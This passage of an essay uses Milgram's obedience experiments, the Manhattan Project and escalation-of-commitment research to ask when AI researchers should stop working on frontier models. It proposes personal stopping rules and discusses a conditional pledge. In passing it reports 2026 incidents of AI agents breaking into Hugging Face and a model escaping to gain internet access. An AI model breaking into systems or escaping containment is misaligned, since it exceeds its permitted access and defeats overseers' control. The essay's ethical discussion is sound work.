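Even if the teachers knew what they were doing, the procedure may have weakened their sense of responsibility for it. Burger thinks it did, partly because the experimenter told anyone who asked that he himself was responsible for any harm to the learner. Burger and two colleagues went through the transcripts of his replication, which stopped at 150 volts, and had judges mark each unprompted remark suggesting that the speaker felt responsible for the learner. Of the participants who stopped early, 66.7% made at least one such remark, compared with 12.2% of those who went on to the end.

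Sympathy for the learner made no such difference. Jarrett (2011), in *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies*, reports that people who voiced more concern for his wellbeing needed more prompting but were just as likely to give the 150-volt shock. So people could worry about the learner and still go on shocking him, as long as they didn't speak of it as their own responsibility.

The gap between 66.7% and 12.2% is large, but it is a correlation. People who had already decided to leave may have said they'd be responsible because they needed a good reason to give the experimenter. The gap also can't show whether gradual escalation mattered, because everyone in the replication faced the same steps. The experimenter's promise to take responsibility could have had the same effect on a panel with only two switches.

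People can also be responsible without feeling responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes the dispute over whether a person must be aware that an act is wrong to be to blame for it, or whether it is enough that she could have been. Some of Burger's obedient participants may have an excuse if awareness is required, but they probably don't if the ability to see the wrong is enough, since the people who stopped had the same information. Milgram's own participants later divided the responsibility for the learner's suffering into percentages. According to Grzyb and Dolinski, those who had disobeyed put most of it on themselves, and those who had obeyed gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. They had had time for remorse by then, but even the obedient participants did not claim to be mere instruments.

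Burger's remarks on time pressure give the teachers a better excuse. When he rehearsed the procedure for his replication, he was surprised by how much the teacher had to do. The teacher had to judge each answer and, if it was wrong, give the right one, find the next switch, announce the voltage, press the switch and find the next question. The instructions told him to work "at a brisk pace", and the experimenter prompted him whenever he paused. Burger cites research showing that people kept busy with other tasks become worse at weighing arguments. He guesses that significantly fewer teachers would have continued if the experimenter had given them a few minutes to decide after the learner's first protest.

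Nobody seems to have tested this. If Burger is right, though, much of the excuse comes from haste, and small steps matter mainly because people had no time to add them up. Someone who takes the same small steps over several years has plenty of time.

### Rotblat and Feynman

Two physicists who worked on the atomic bomb have described a situation closer to the engineer's. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb during the Second World War, worked for years towards a weapon that many of them had dreaded at the start. Most had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first.

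Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, saw in early 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he spent months looking for a reason that would allow him to work on it and settled on deterrence, since Hitler might not use a bomb if the other side had one too. When he asked his old professor in Poland for advice, the professor said he wouldn't work on a bomb himself, but that Rotblat had to follow his own conscience. After Germany invaded Poland, Rotblat began experiments in Liverpool, and in early 1944 he moved to the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

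Joseph Rotblat had doubts almost at once. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls seeing the size of the American effort and concluding that Germany could hardly match it. He kept working, unhappily, because he couldn't rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Rotblat was shocked but stayed. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

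*Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) opens with the remark that an "infinite number of small events" influences what people do, and Sabini and Silver might have agreed. But the news about Germany was a large event, and it removed the only reason Rotblat had accepted for being on the project. Asked in 1989 why others in his position had stayed, he said that people respond differently to the same events, and that he had felt specially responsible because he had started the work in England. In taking responsibility, he sounds like the people in Burger's transcripts who stopped.

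*Rotblat Account*, the museum's extract from the 1985 essay, lists the reasons Rotblat's colleagues had for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Others thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral scruples and left the decision to others. In the National Security Archive interview, he says that some felt, "having gone so far", that they wanted to see the test. This is again the wish to finish, which was strongest when the project was nearly complete.

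Security officers had compiled a file accusing Rotblat of spying, and although they admitted that it was worthless, they also forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was worry about his wife in Poland, so his departure gave his colleagues no warning.

Rotblat published his account four decades after the events. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that Rotblat's own papers contradict parts of it. The historian who interviewed him in 1989 was surprised that he had heard about Germany as early as October 1944. His departure in 1944 is not in doubt, but his account of his motives calls for more caution.

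Richard Feynman was a doctoral student at Princeton when he joined the Manhattan Project. In a 1981 interview printed in *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, he says he was reluctant to interrupt his research, but the thought of the weapon scared him. If the Americans could build it, so could the Germans, and he felt he had to help. After Germany was defeated, he kept working. "I simply didn't think, okay?" he says, and he calls his failure to reconsider immoral.

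Feynman attributes his continued work on the atomic bomb to people's tendency to keep working to make a project succeed once they have decided to do it, not to small steps. He also had a clear point at which to reconsider, which people drawn in by small steps are supposed to lack. Germany's surrender in May 1945 was news all over the world, and it came three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. His one excuse, which he hardly mentions, is that his wife died that June.

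Not thinking of something is a poor excuse when a person ought to have thought of it. *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* gives the example of people who leave a dog in a hot car without realizing it. Most of us blame them anyway. Fischer and Tognazzini discuss a woman who forgets a close friend's birthday, and trace her responsibility to something she could have done earlier, such as writing the date on a calendar. If she had taken every reasonable precaution and still forgotten, they wouldn't blame her. Feynman could have written himself a note in 1943 that he was working on the bomb because of Germany.

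Still, we don't know that he would have left. He might have concluded, as some colleagues did, that the bomb would end the war with Japan sooner. If that was a good enough reason, his work in the summer of 1945 was not wrong, and his only fault was that he didn't ask himself whether to continue.

### When small steps reduce blame

These cases suggest four conditions under which small steps would excuse someone who went on: she couldn't have foreseen where they led, no step differed in kind from the ones before it, she had no time to think, and nobody warned her. The table applies these conditions to a teacher in the versions of the experiment where the learner spoke and to a researcher who has worked on several frontier models.

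| Condition | Milgram's teacher | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Couldn't foresee the end | Partly true. He saw the 450-volt switch, but didn't expect the learner to beg for release | Mostly false. She doesn't know what the last model will be, but has read what it might do |
| No breakpoint | False from 150 volts on | False. In 2026 alone there were break-ins, a first "Critical" rating and disputed military contracts |
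| No time to think | Largely true | False. She has weeks or months between models |
| Nobody to warn her | Partly true. The learner protested, but the expert in the room said to continue | False. Colleagues have resigned in public and more than 1,300 employees have signed a letter |

The teacher has a fairly good excuse for pressing the switch after 150 volts. He had a few seconds to respond to a demand he hadn't expected, while the experimenter, who seemed to know about such things, told him to go on. The excuse gets weaker with each further switch, because he hears the learner's protests again and has had longer to take them in. By 345 volts, when the learner has gone silent, he can hardly say that events moved too fast for him. So a long series of steps eventually weakens his excuse.

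Gradual escalation gives an AI researcher very little excuse for going on. People at AI companies complain about the pace, and OpenAI's main releases in 2026 were as little as four weeks apart. But even in a busy year she has evenings and holidays to think, and she can talk to friends outside the company. She also has a say in how closely she examines what she is doing, unlike the teacher in the obedience experiments, who had to keep up with the word list.

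Her excuse is better for her early work. Someone who helped with a language model in 2020, when it could write passable essays and not much else, may have had no good reason to expect what followed. That excuse covers the 2020 model and perhaps the next one or two, but not a model she starts on after other companies have had to clean up after her employer's agents. A new graduate who joined last month to maintain the chips may also know much less than she does, but ignorance is a separate excuse from gradual escalation.

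Drift in her standards is the hardest part to judge. If years of small changes have altered what she finds acceptable, she may read the warnings and sincerely find them exaggerated. But there is little evidence of such drift among AI staff, so we can't assume it in her favour. Some of the warnings also come from people who worked beside her through the same changes, which makes it hard to claim that nobody in her position could have seen the danger.

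She may have other excuses. Her visa may depend on her job, or her child's medical treatment may depend on her health insurance. These can be much better excuses than gradual escalation, because refusing at any step, including the first, could mean losing the visa or the treatment.

### The employee who thinks the work is right

Many employees would say they need no excuse, because they don't think they are doing anything wrong. An engineer may have read every warning and still believe she should help with the next model, perhaps because she thinks it is safer for a careful company to lead than a careless one. If she is right, her work is justified, and it makes no difference how gradually she came to do it.

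If an engineer is wrong to think she should continue, her belief may still excuse her, depending on how she came to hold it. A doctor who has read all his journals and follows their advice is not to blame when the advice turns out to be mistaken. An engineer who has looked hard for the best objections, and asked people with no stake in the company, is in a similar position. An engineer who has only heard colleagues argue for continuing over lunch is more like a doctor who makes a mistake because he didn't read his journals.

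Small steps are then a reason to distrust the belief that going on is right. Rotblat observed that the thinking at Los Alamos gradually changed from needing the bomb as a deterrent to needing to use it to end the war quickly. The new reason may have been a good one, since wars do change. But when the reason changes and the work doesn't, people may have chosen the new reason because it lets them continue. A physicist could have asked himself whether he would have joined in 1943 only to shorten the war with Japan. Some would have, and they had nothing to explain. An engineer who joined to make AI safe and now stays because customers find it useful could likewise ask whether they would have joined for that reason.

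Some psychologists think Milgram's participants also believed they were doing right. The Psychologist describes this theory, called engaged followership, as the most prominent one today. It holds that people do bad things willingly because they see them as serving a larger cause, which in the laboratory was science. Grzyb and Dolinski find the support for it weak, citing an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when the experimenter presented the study as a marketing test with no scientific purpose. The theory is more plausible for AI companies, because many of their staff chose their employer for its stated goals, while Milgram's participants signed up for a one-hour study that paid $4.50.

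A committed employee of this sort would probably have agreed to a larger step too, so small steps don't explain what she did. If she concludes after a disaster that she was wrong, she can say she was honestly mistaken, but she can't plausibly say she never noticed how far things had gone, because she spent years explaining why they should go further.

Other employees are less certain. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that working on the next model is right and a 40% chance that it is seriously wrong, and she goes ahead. Her decision may be reasonable, depending on what is at stake either way. But if the work is wrong, she can't claim that small steps kept her from seeing that, because she already suspected that it might be.

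## Should staff set their own stopping points?

An engineer who suspects that she may one day go too far can do something about it now. She can fix a stopping point, a condition on which she will refuse to go on, before any model meets it. The argument that she ought to do this runs roughly as follows:

1. Somewhere in the sequence of models, helping could become seriously wrong.
2. When she gets there, the next model will look much like the last, so she will probably feel no strong reason to stop.
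3. She can't rely on anyone else to stop her.
4. A stopping point fixed in advance would make her more likely to stop in time, and costs little to set.
5. A person who can cheaply make herself less likely to do something seriously wrong ought to do so.

Most people accept the last claim in everyday life. Someone who drives to a party and plans to drink should arrange a ride home before his first glass, because after the fourth he will be a poor judge of whether he can drive safely.

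More than half of Milgram's participants refused at some point, and they are unlikely to have come to the laboratory with a limit in mind. So a stronger version of the argument, that only a line fixed beforehand can stop a person in a graded series, can't be right. The version above requires only that a limit would help, though opponents can still dispute it on several points.

| Claim | Who rejects it | Why |
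|---|---|---|
| Helping could become seriously wrong | Staff who think a careful company must lead | Their work makes things better at every step |
| The next model will look much like the last | People who expect a breakpoint | A break-in or a military contract is hard to miss |
| She can't rely on anyone else | People who trust safety frameworks | Companies have thresholds and have halted work |
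| A limit would help at little cost | People who doubt willpower, and Tenenbaum and Raffman | People move their own limits, and a rational person can stop at an acceptable point without a plan |

The staff in the top row would need to be very sure of themselves, because the argument is only that helping *could* become wrong. An engineer who wants her company to lead because it is more careful than its rivals could write down what would convince her that it isn't more careful. The departures of Kalinowski and Turner, each over a definite event, support people who expect a breakpoint. But most of Milgram's teachers heard the learner ask to be let out and pressed the next switch anyway, so a breakpoint doesn't guarantee that people will stop there. Experiments can partly answer whether setting a limit would help.

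### Do limits set in advance hold?

An engineer who sets a stopping point is in much the same position as an investor who decides beforehand when to pull out. In 1979 the psychologists Joel Brockner, Myril Shaw and Jeffrey Rubin studied people who could keep spending money in the hope of winning a prize, and compared limits set publicly with limits set privately. *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) lists this difference among the conditions that affect how far people escalate. It presumably matters because breaking a limit that others know about is embarrassing. The paper also lists whether people have to act to continue or to stop. An employee has to act to stop working on the next model, which makes quitting harder.

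Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of getting people to respond to bad news about an investment. The three that worked best were setting minimum targets in advance and changing course if the investment missed them, making failure less threatening, and judging people by how they reached their decision rather than by how it turned out. Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, add that people who expected others to judge them by the results of their first investment became more committed to it. Writing out the advantages and disadvantages of each option did not reduce escalation. That is discouraging for an engineer who has no limit and plans to weigh the pros and cons again before each model.

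A limit may work less well if the person bound by it also set it. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, gave senior executives a failing new product and tested five ways of making them drop it. Executives who chose their own stopping rule at the launch stayed committed almost as strongly as before. A rule fixed for them in advance worked much better, and giving the decision to a new person worked slightly better still. None of the methods completely removed the bias toward continuing. The executives also read the figures as better than they were, so a rule that relied on their judgment of the product's performance left them room to keep going.

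These results conflict on whether self-set limits work. I would trust the pessimistic one more here because its participants were experienced managers. It is hard to impose a rule on an engineer, but she can let someone else decide whether she has reached her limit.

Henderson and colleagues tested something closer to a personal resolution. They had 183 people at the University of Hamburg take a supposed test of general knowledge. Each person chose one of three strategies and wrote down why it was the best, which tends to make people stick with a choice. One group then repeated to themselves, "If I receive disappointing feedback, then I'll switch my strategy!" A second group resolved to think about how things had been going. A third resolved only to work with the best strategy, and a fourth made no resolution.

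The computer showed each person either nine successes or one in the ten most recent rounds. Everyone later received the same mediocre score for the first half of the test. The table gives the share who changed strategy.

| Resolution | Recent rounds went badly | Recent rounds went well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% |
| Use the best strategy | 39% | 36% |
| Switch after disappointing feedback | 58% | 57% |
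| Think after disappointing feedback | 70% | 35% |

A general good intention made almost no difference, but planning a specific response to a specific event did. People who had planned to think also took account of whether things were improving. Each percentage comes from only 22 to 24 people, so the exact values mean little. In a second experiment, time pressure strengthened the effect of planning to switch but not of planning to think. An engineer might therefore plan to think when she has months, and plan a specific action for the weeks before a release.

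Unlike changing strategy in a quiz, leaving a job means giving up a great deal. Competition may also weaken limits. In three experiments on competitive escalation, with a total of 1,229 participants, people who set themselves a limit for dropping out escalated just as much as others, but learning what had happened to other people reduced escalation. If that carries over to a race between AI companies, an engineer might gain more from talking to someone who has left than from writing a rule alone.

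### Why people break their own rules

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), explains why people make rules for themselves and then break them. He argues that delay reduces the value of a reward steeply at first and more slowly after that. For example, if a reward's value after *D* days is its full value divided by 1 + *D*, a one-day delay cuts it to a half and a two-day delay to a third.

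A woman values a drink at 10 and a clear head the next day at 18, and she discounts each by dividing its value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. A week ahead, the drink is worth 10/8 = 1.25 to her and the clear head 18/9 = 2, so she plans to stay sober. On the evening itself, only the date has changed, but the drink is now worth 10 and the clear head 18/2 = 9, so she drinks.

But suppose she sees tonight's choice as also deciding the next two nights. Three drinks are now worth 10 + 5 + 3.3 = 18.3, and three clear mornings are worth 9 + 6 + 4.5 = 19.5, so she stays sober. Ainslie thinks personal rules work this way. She gives up the drink because breaking the rule tonight would be evidence that she will break it tomorrow, and then she would lose all the mornings.

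Ainslie's theory also explains why people prefer bright lines for themselves. Someone who resolves to "drink less" can call tonight an exception, and no single exception seems to break the rule. An engineer who has resolved not to work on anything "too dangerous" has the same problem with every model. But Ainslie warned that rules can make a person rigid, or lead her to give up altogether after one lapse because she no longer believes in the rule.

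The theory only partly fits the engineer, because the drinker suffers the harm from her own drinking, whereas most of the harm from an AI model would fall on strangers. If the engineer cares little about them, adding up the harm from all the future models won't change her mind.

The philosopher Richard Holton is more concerned with when a person may change her mind. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he describes a resolution as an intention formed partly to withstand desires she expects to have later. She shows weakness of will if she revises it too readily. He thinks temptation often changes people's judgment as well as their desires. For example, a man who has given up smoking may come to believe sincerely that one cigarette would do no harm.

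Holton therefore thinks it is reasonable not to reopen a resolution while facing the temptation it was meant to resist, but reasonable to reopen it when circumstances have changed so that it no longer serves its purpose. An engineer who planned to stop if her company's safeguards failed could reconsider after learning that the reported failure never happened. An impressive new model and an excited team would not be good reasons to reconsider, since she expected both when she set the limit.

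Holton argues that it can be reasonable to ignore an argument that seems good at the time. A habit of not reconsidering may sometimes make a person miss a good argument, but in his view she would do worse by reconsidering every time. His case is stronger the less reliable her later judgment will be. There is little evidence that employees' standards drift, but the habit protects an employee if they do and does her little harm if they don't.

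### Red lines and a conditional pledge

In 2026 several people asked staff at AI companies to think about when they would stop. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he urged researchers to consider "what the next few years will actually feel like" (Fortune, 2026). The 1,300 employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" that summer addressed the US government instead, in language Fortune calls careful and slightly vague.

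Some signers made much stronger statements of their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming rapid growth of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race." Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project. Rotblat's reason for leaving that project was, in effect, a stopping point.

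The blogger lovkush thinks that employees of frontier AI companies, especially those who fear a catastrophe or signed the letter, are obliged to state regularly and in public what their red lines are and whether they would leave. The Anthropic researcher whom lovkush met at a party objected that this would become a formality, with people copying a standard statement that had no consequences.

lovkush then suggested that staff post one sentence every six months, declaring that they had weighed the risks and benefits and decided to stay or to leave. People could copy that too, but lovkush expected most of them to feel uncomfortable about posting it if they hadn't really thought. When that didn't appeal either, lovkush offered a private conversation twice a year. The researcher feared an inquisition and began to ask how lovkush would like to discuss big questions in life every six months, but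 broke off, because the answer was obviously yes. They parted without exchanging contact details.

Of these ideas, I think the private conversation is the best for getting people to think, and the public red line is the best for getting them to act. lovkush cites the reception of Turner's essay as a sign that such statements are valuable, but Turner was explaining a decision he had already made. Readers can learn from his explanation, though it doesn't show that publishing a limit beforehand would make anyone keep it.

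*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, proposes a more ambitious plan based on a conditional pledge. Each signer promises to stop working on model capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier company make the same promise. The provisional list of companies is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could take a holiday or unpaid leave, or come to the office and work only on safety.

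A website would publish how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies, and would keep the signers' names secret until enough people had joined. The numbers *N* and *K* are not yet set, because the plan begins with a survey asking staff which version they would accept. The plan was inspired by a group of biologists who agreed to stop work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

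With the pledge, a torturer who sees no good in leaving his button alone when 999 others will press theirs can promise to refuse if they refuse, and he risks nothing until they do. But every company on the list has to reach *N*, so the company with the most reluctant staff determines whether the pledge takes effect. If each of the seven had a 70% chance of getting there, to invent a figure, and the chances were independent, all seven would succeed about 8% of the time. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise the chance to 17%, but those companies could then keep working.

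The proposal also faces practical obstacles. The organizers would have to check that signers work at these companies without alerting their employers, and the proposal offers no safe way to do so. Signers could lose their jobs, which would leave those on H-1B visas 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers in China could face worse.

The proposer asked commenters to state their connection to frontier AI research, but nobody in the discussion claimed to work at a frontier company. One commenter doubted that a walkout would slow progress if progress depends more on computing power than on researchers. The same commenter thought a year-long pause would need people from xAI, because less trustworthy companies were only two to five months behind. The proposer replied that companies still need their researchers, though perhaps not for much longer.

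The pledge has a more basic weakness for someone who fears going too far. If too few people sign, she can keep her promise and still work on every future model, so she also needs a limit of her own.

### Arguments against a personal limit

The objection that any line is arbitrary is no stronger here than it was against the man with the dial, but a badly chosen line is a more serious worry. The man in Milgram's laboratory who drew his line at 450 volts had chosen the last switch on the panel. An engineer who resolves to leave if her company is about to cause human extinction has also set her limit at the very end. She may even feel freer to carry on because she has a limit and hasn't reached it.

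New facts can also make a limit wrong. Pala and colleagues point out that a stopping condition set beforehand makes it harder to work out what has gone wrong as a project develops. An engineer might leave over an incident that turned out to be trivial, just when her company was repairing the real fault. She needs some way to change her limit, but Boulding's executives show the risk of letting her change it whenever she likes. A reasonable compromise is to let her tighten it at any time but loosen it only on dates she has fixed in advance.

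People who argue for staying say that an employee who leaves loses influence and is replaced by someone less careful. In the online thread *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a commenter who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 50% gives this reason for staying, arguing that the replacement would be almost as good at the work and care far less about the danger. The commenter wants concerned staff to stay until many of them can press for a pause together, and thinks a strike now would only get them fired but one in a year or two might achieve something. The person who had urged staff to quit replied that a strike by expensive researchers would cause a small media storm, and that a company would hesitate to fire them during it.

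If an employee's replacement would do 90% of what she does, leaving removes only a tenth of her contribution. That is a good argument against leaving in order to slow the company down, but it doesn't answer the objection that she shouldn't do seriously wrong work herself, and it isn't a reason to avoid declining a task or asking an awkward question. Staying until staff can act together also sets no date, because people can say "in a year or two" every year. If AI systems take over more of the research, a walkout will have less effect the longer people wait, so someone who stays for this reason needs a limit more than most.

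A limit could even increase an employee's influence. A manager who knows that ten engineers will refuse a certain kind of work has a reason to avoid that work, but he also has a reason to keep those engineers off sensitive projects and to hire people without such scruples. It is unclear which effect would be larger. An employee can avoid being sidelined by telling only one person she trusts about her limit, although she then gives up whatever extra strength a public limit has.

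Finally, companies already have thresholds and have halted work several times. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face breach the first he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. But a company can rewrite the framework that contains its thresholds, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. An employee who relies on the framework should at least decide what she will do if it changes.

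### An invented rule and the events of 2026

Suppose that our engineer works at OpenAI and wrote the following rule in January 2026. Both she and the rule are invented.

| Part | What she wrote |
|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI confirms that one of its models got into a system or network it was meant to stay out of. Cases announced together count once |
| First time | I ask my manager in writing what failed and what will change. If I have no answer in 30 days, I treat it as the second time |
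| Second time within a year | I do no work that makes models more capable until people outside the company have confirmed the repair |
| Training resumes without that confirmation | I resign 60 days later unless it arrives |
| Checker | My sister, a nurse, keeps a copy and decides whether the trigger has occurred |
| Review | The first week of January and July. I may loosen the rule only then, and never while I am waiting for an answer or a repair |

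In February OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, and the rule required no action from her. She reviewed the rule in early July and left it unchanged. Later that month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so she wrote to her manager. OpenAI tightened its controls and let outside researchers examine what had happened, and we can assume she received an answer and carried on. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, the rule again required no action from her.

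The second time was the September escape, when the model gained limited internet access. She might have said that this was hardly a break-in, but her sister would only have had to ask whether the model was meant to have that access. She gave up nothing by following the rule for the rest of the month, because OpenAI had itself halted the training.

On 1 October her colleagues went back to training and she didn't. Unless outsiders had already confirmed the repair, she now had until 30 November. On 18 November OpenAI published its new safety requirements. With twelve days left and a good salary to lose, she would have been strongly tempted to accept them as enough. The requirements may have been a real improvement, but they were the company's own account, and she had written in January that she wanted one from outsiders.

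The rule seems too strict in one respect, since she would still have had to resign in November if OpenAI had moved her to safety work in October. It is also lenient, because it counts announcements rather than incidents, and a company could announce ten break-ins on one day. But Anthropic reported breaches of three organizations together, and if the rule had counted incidents, an engineer there with the same rule would have gone straight past the letter to her manager.

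The rule also fits 2026 suspiciously well, because anyone who invents it afterwards knows what happened. In January she might just as easily have chosen another trigger.

| Trigger | When it would first have fired at OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The company treats a model as High in cybersecurity | February |
| A model breaks into an outside system | July |
| The company rates a model Critical | September |
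| A model beats OpenAI's previous best on Epoch's index by more than six points | Not by the release of Astra |

The last of these looks the most scientific, but it would have been useless because the year's largest gain up to then was about five points. The February trigger would have fired over a label that OpenAI applied as a precaution. She could reasonably have responded with a letter, but resigning would have been hard to defend.

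A trigger that depends on a break-in, however it is worded, can't fire until somebody has suffered one. That is tolerable only if people can recover from the first failure. She would do better to add a trigger that can fire earlier, such as Coxon's limit on models that can create their own successors. An engineer on the inside would probably know when that work had begun.
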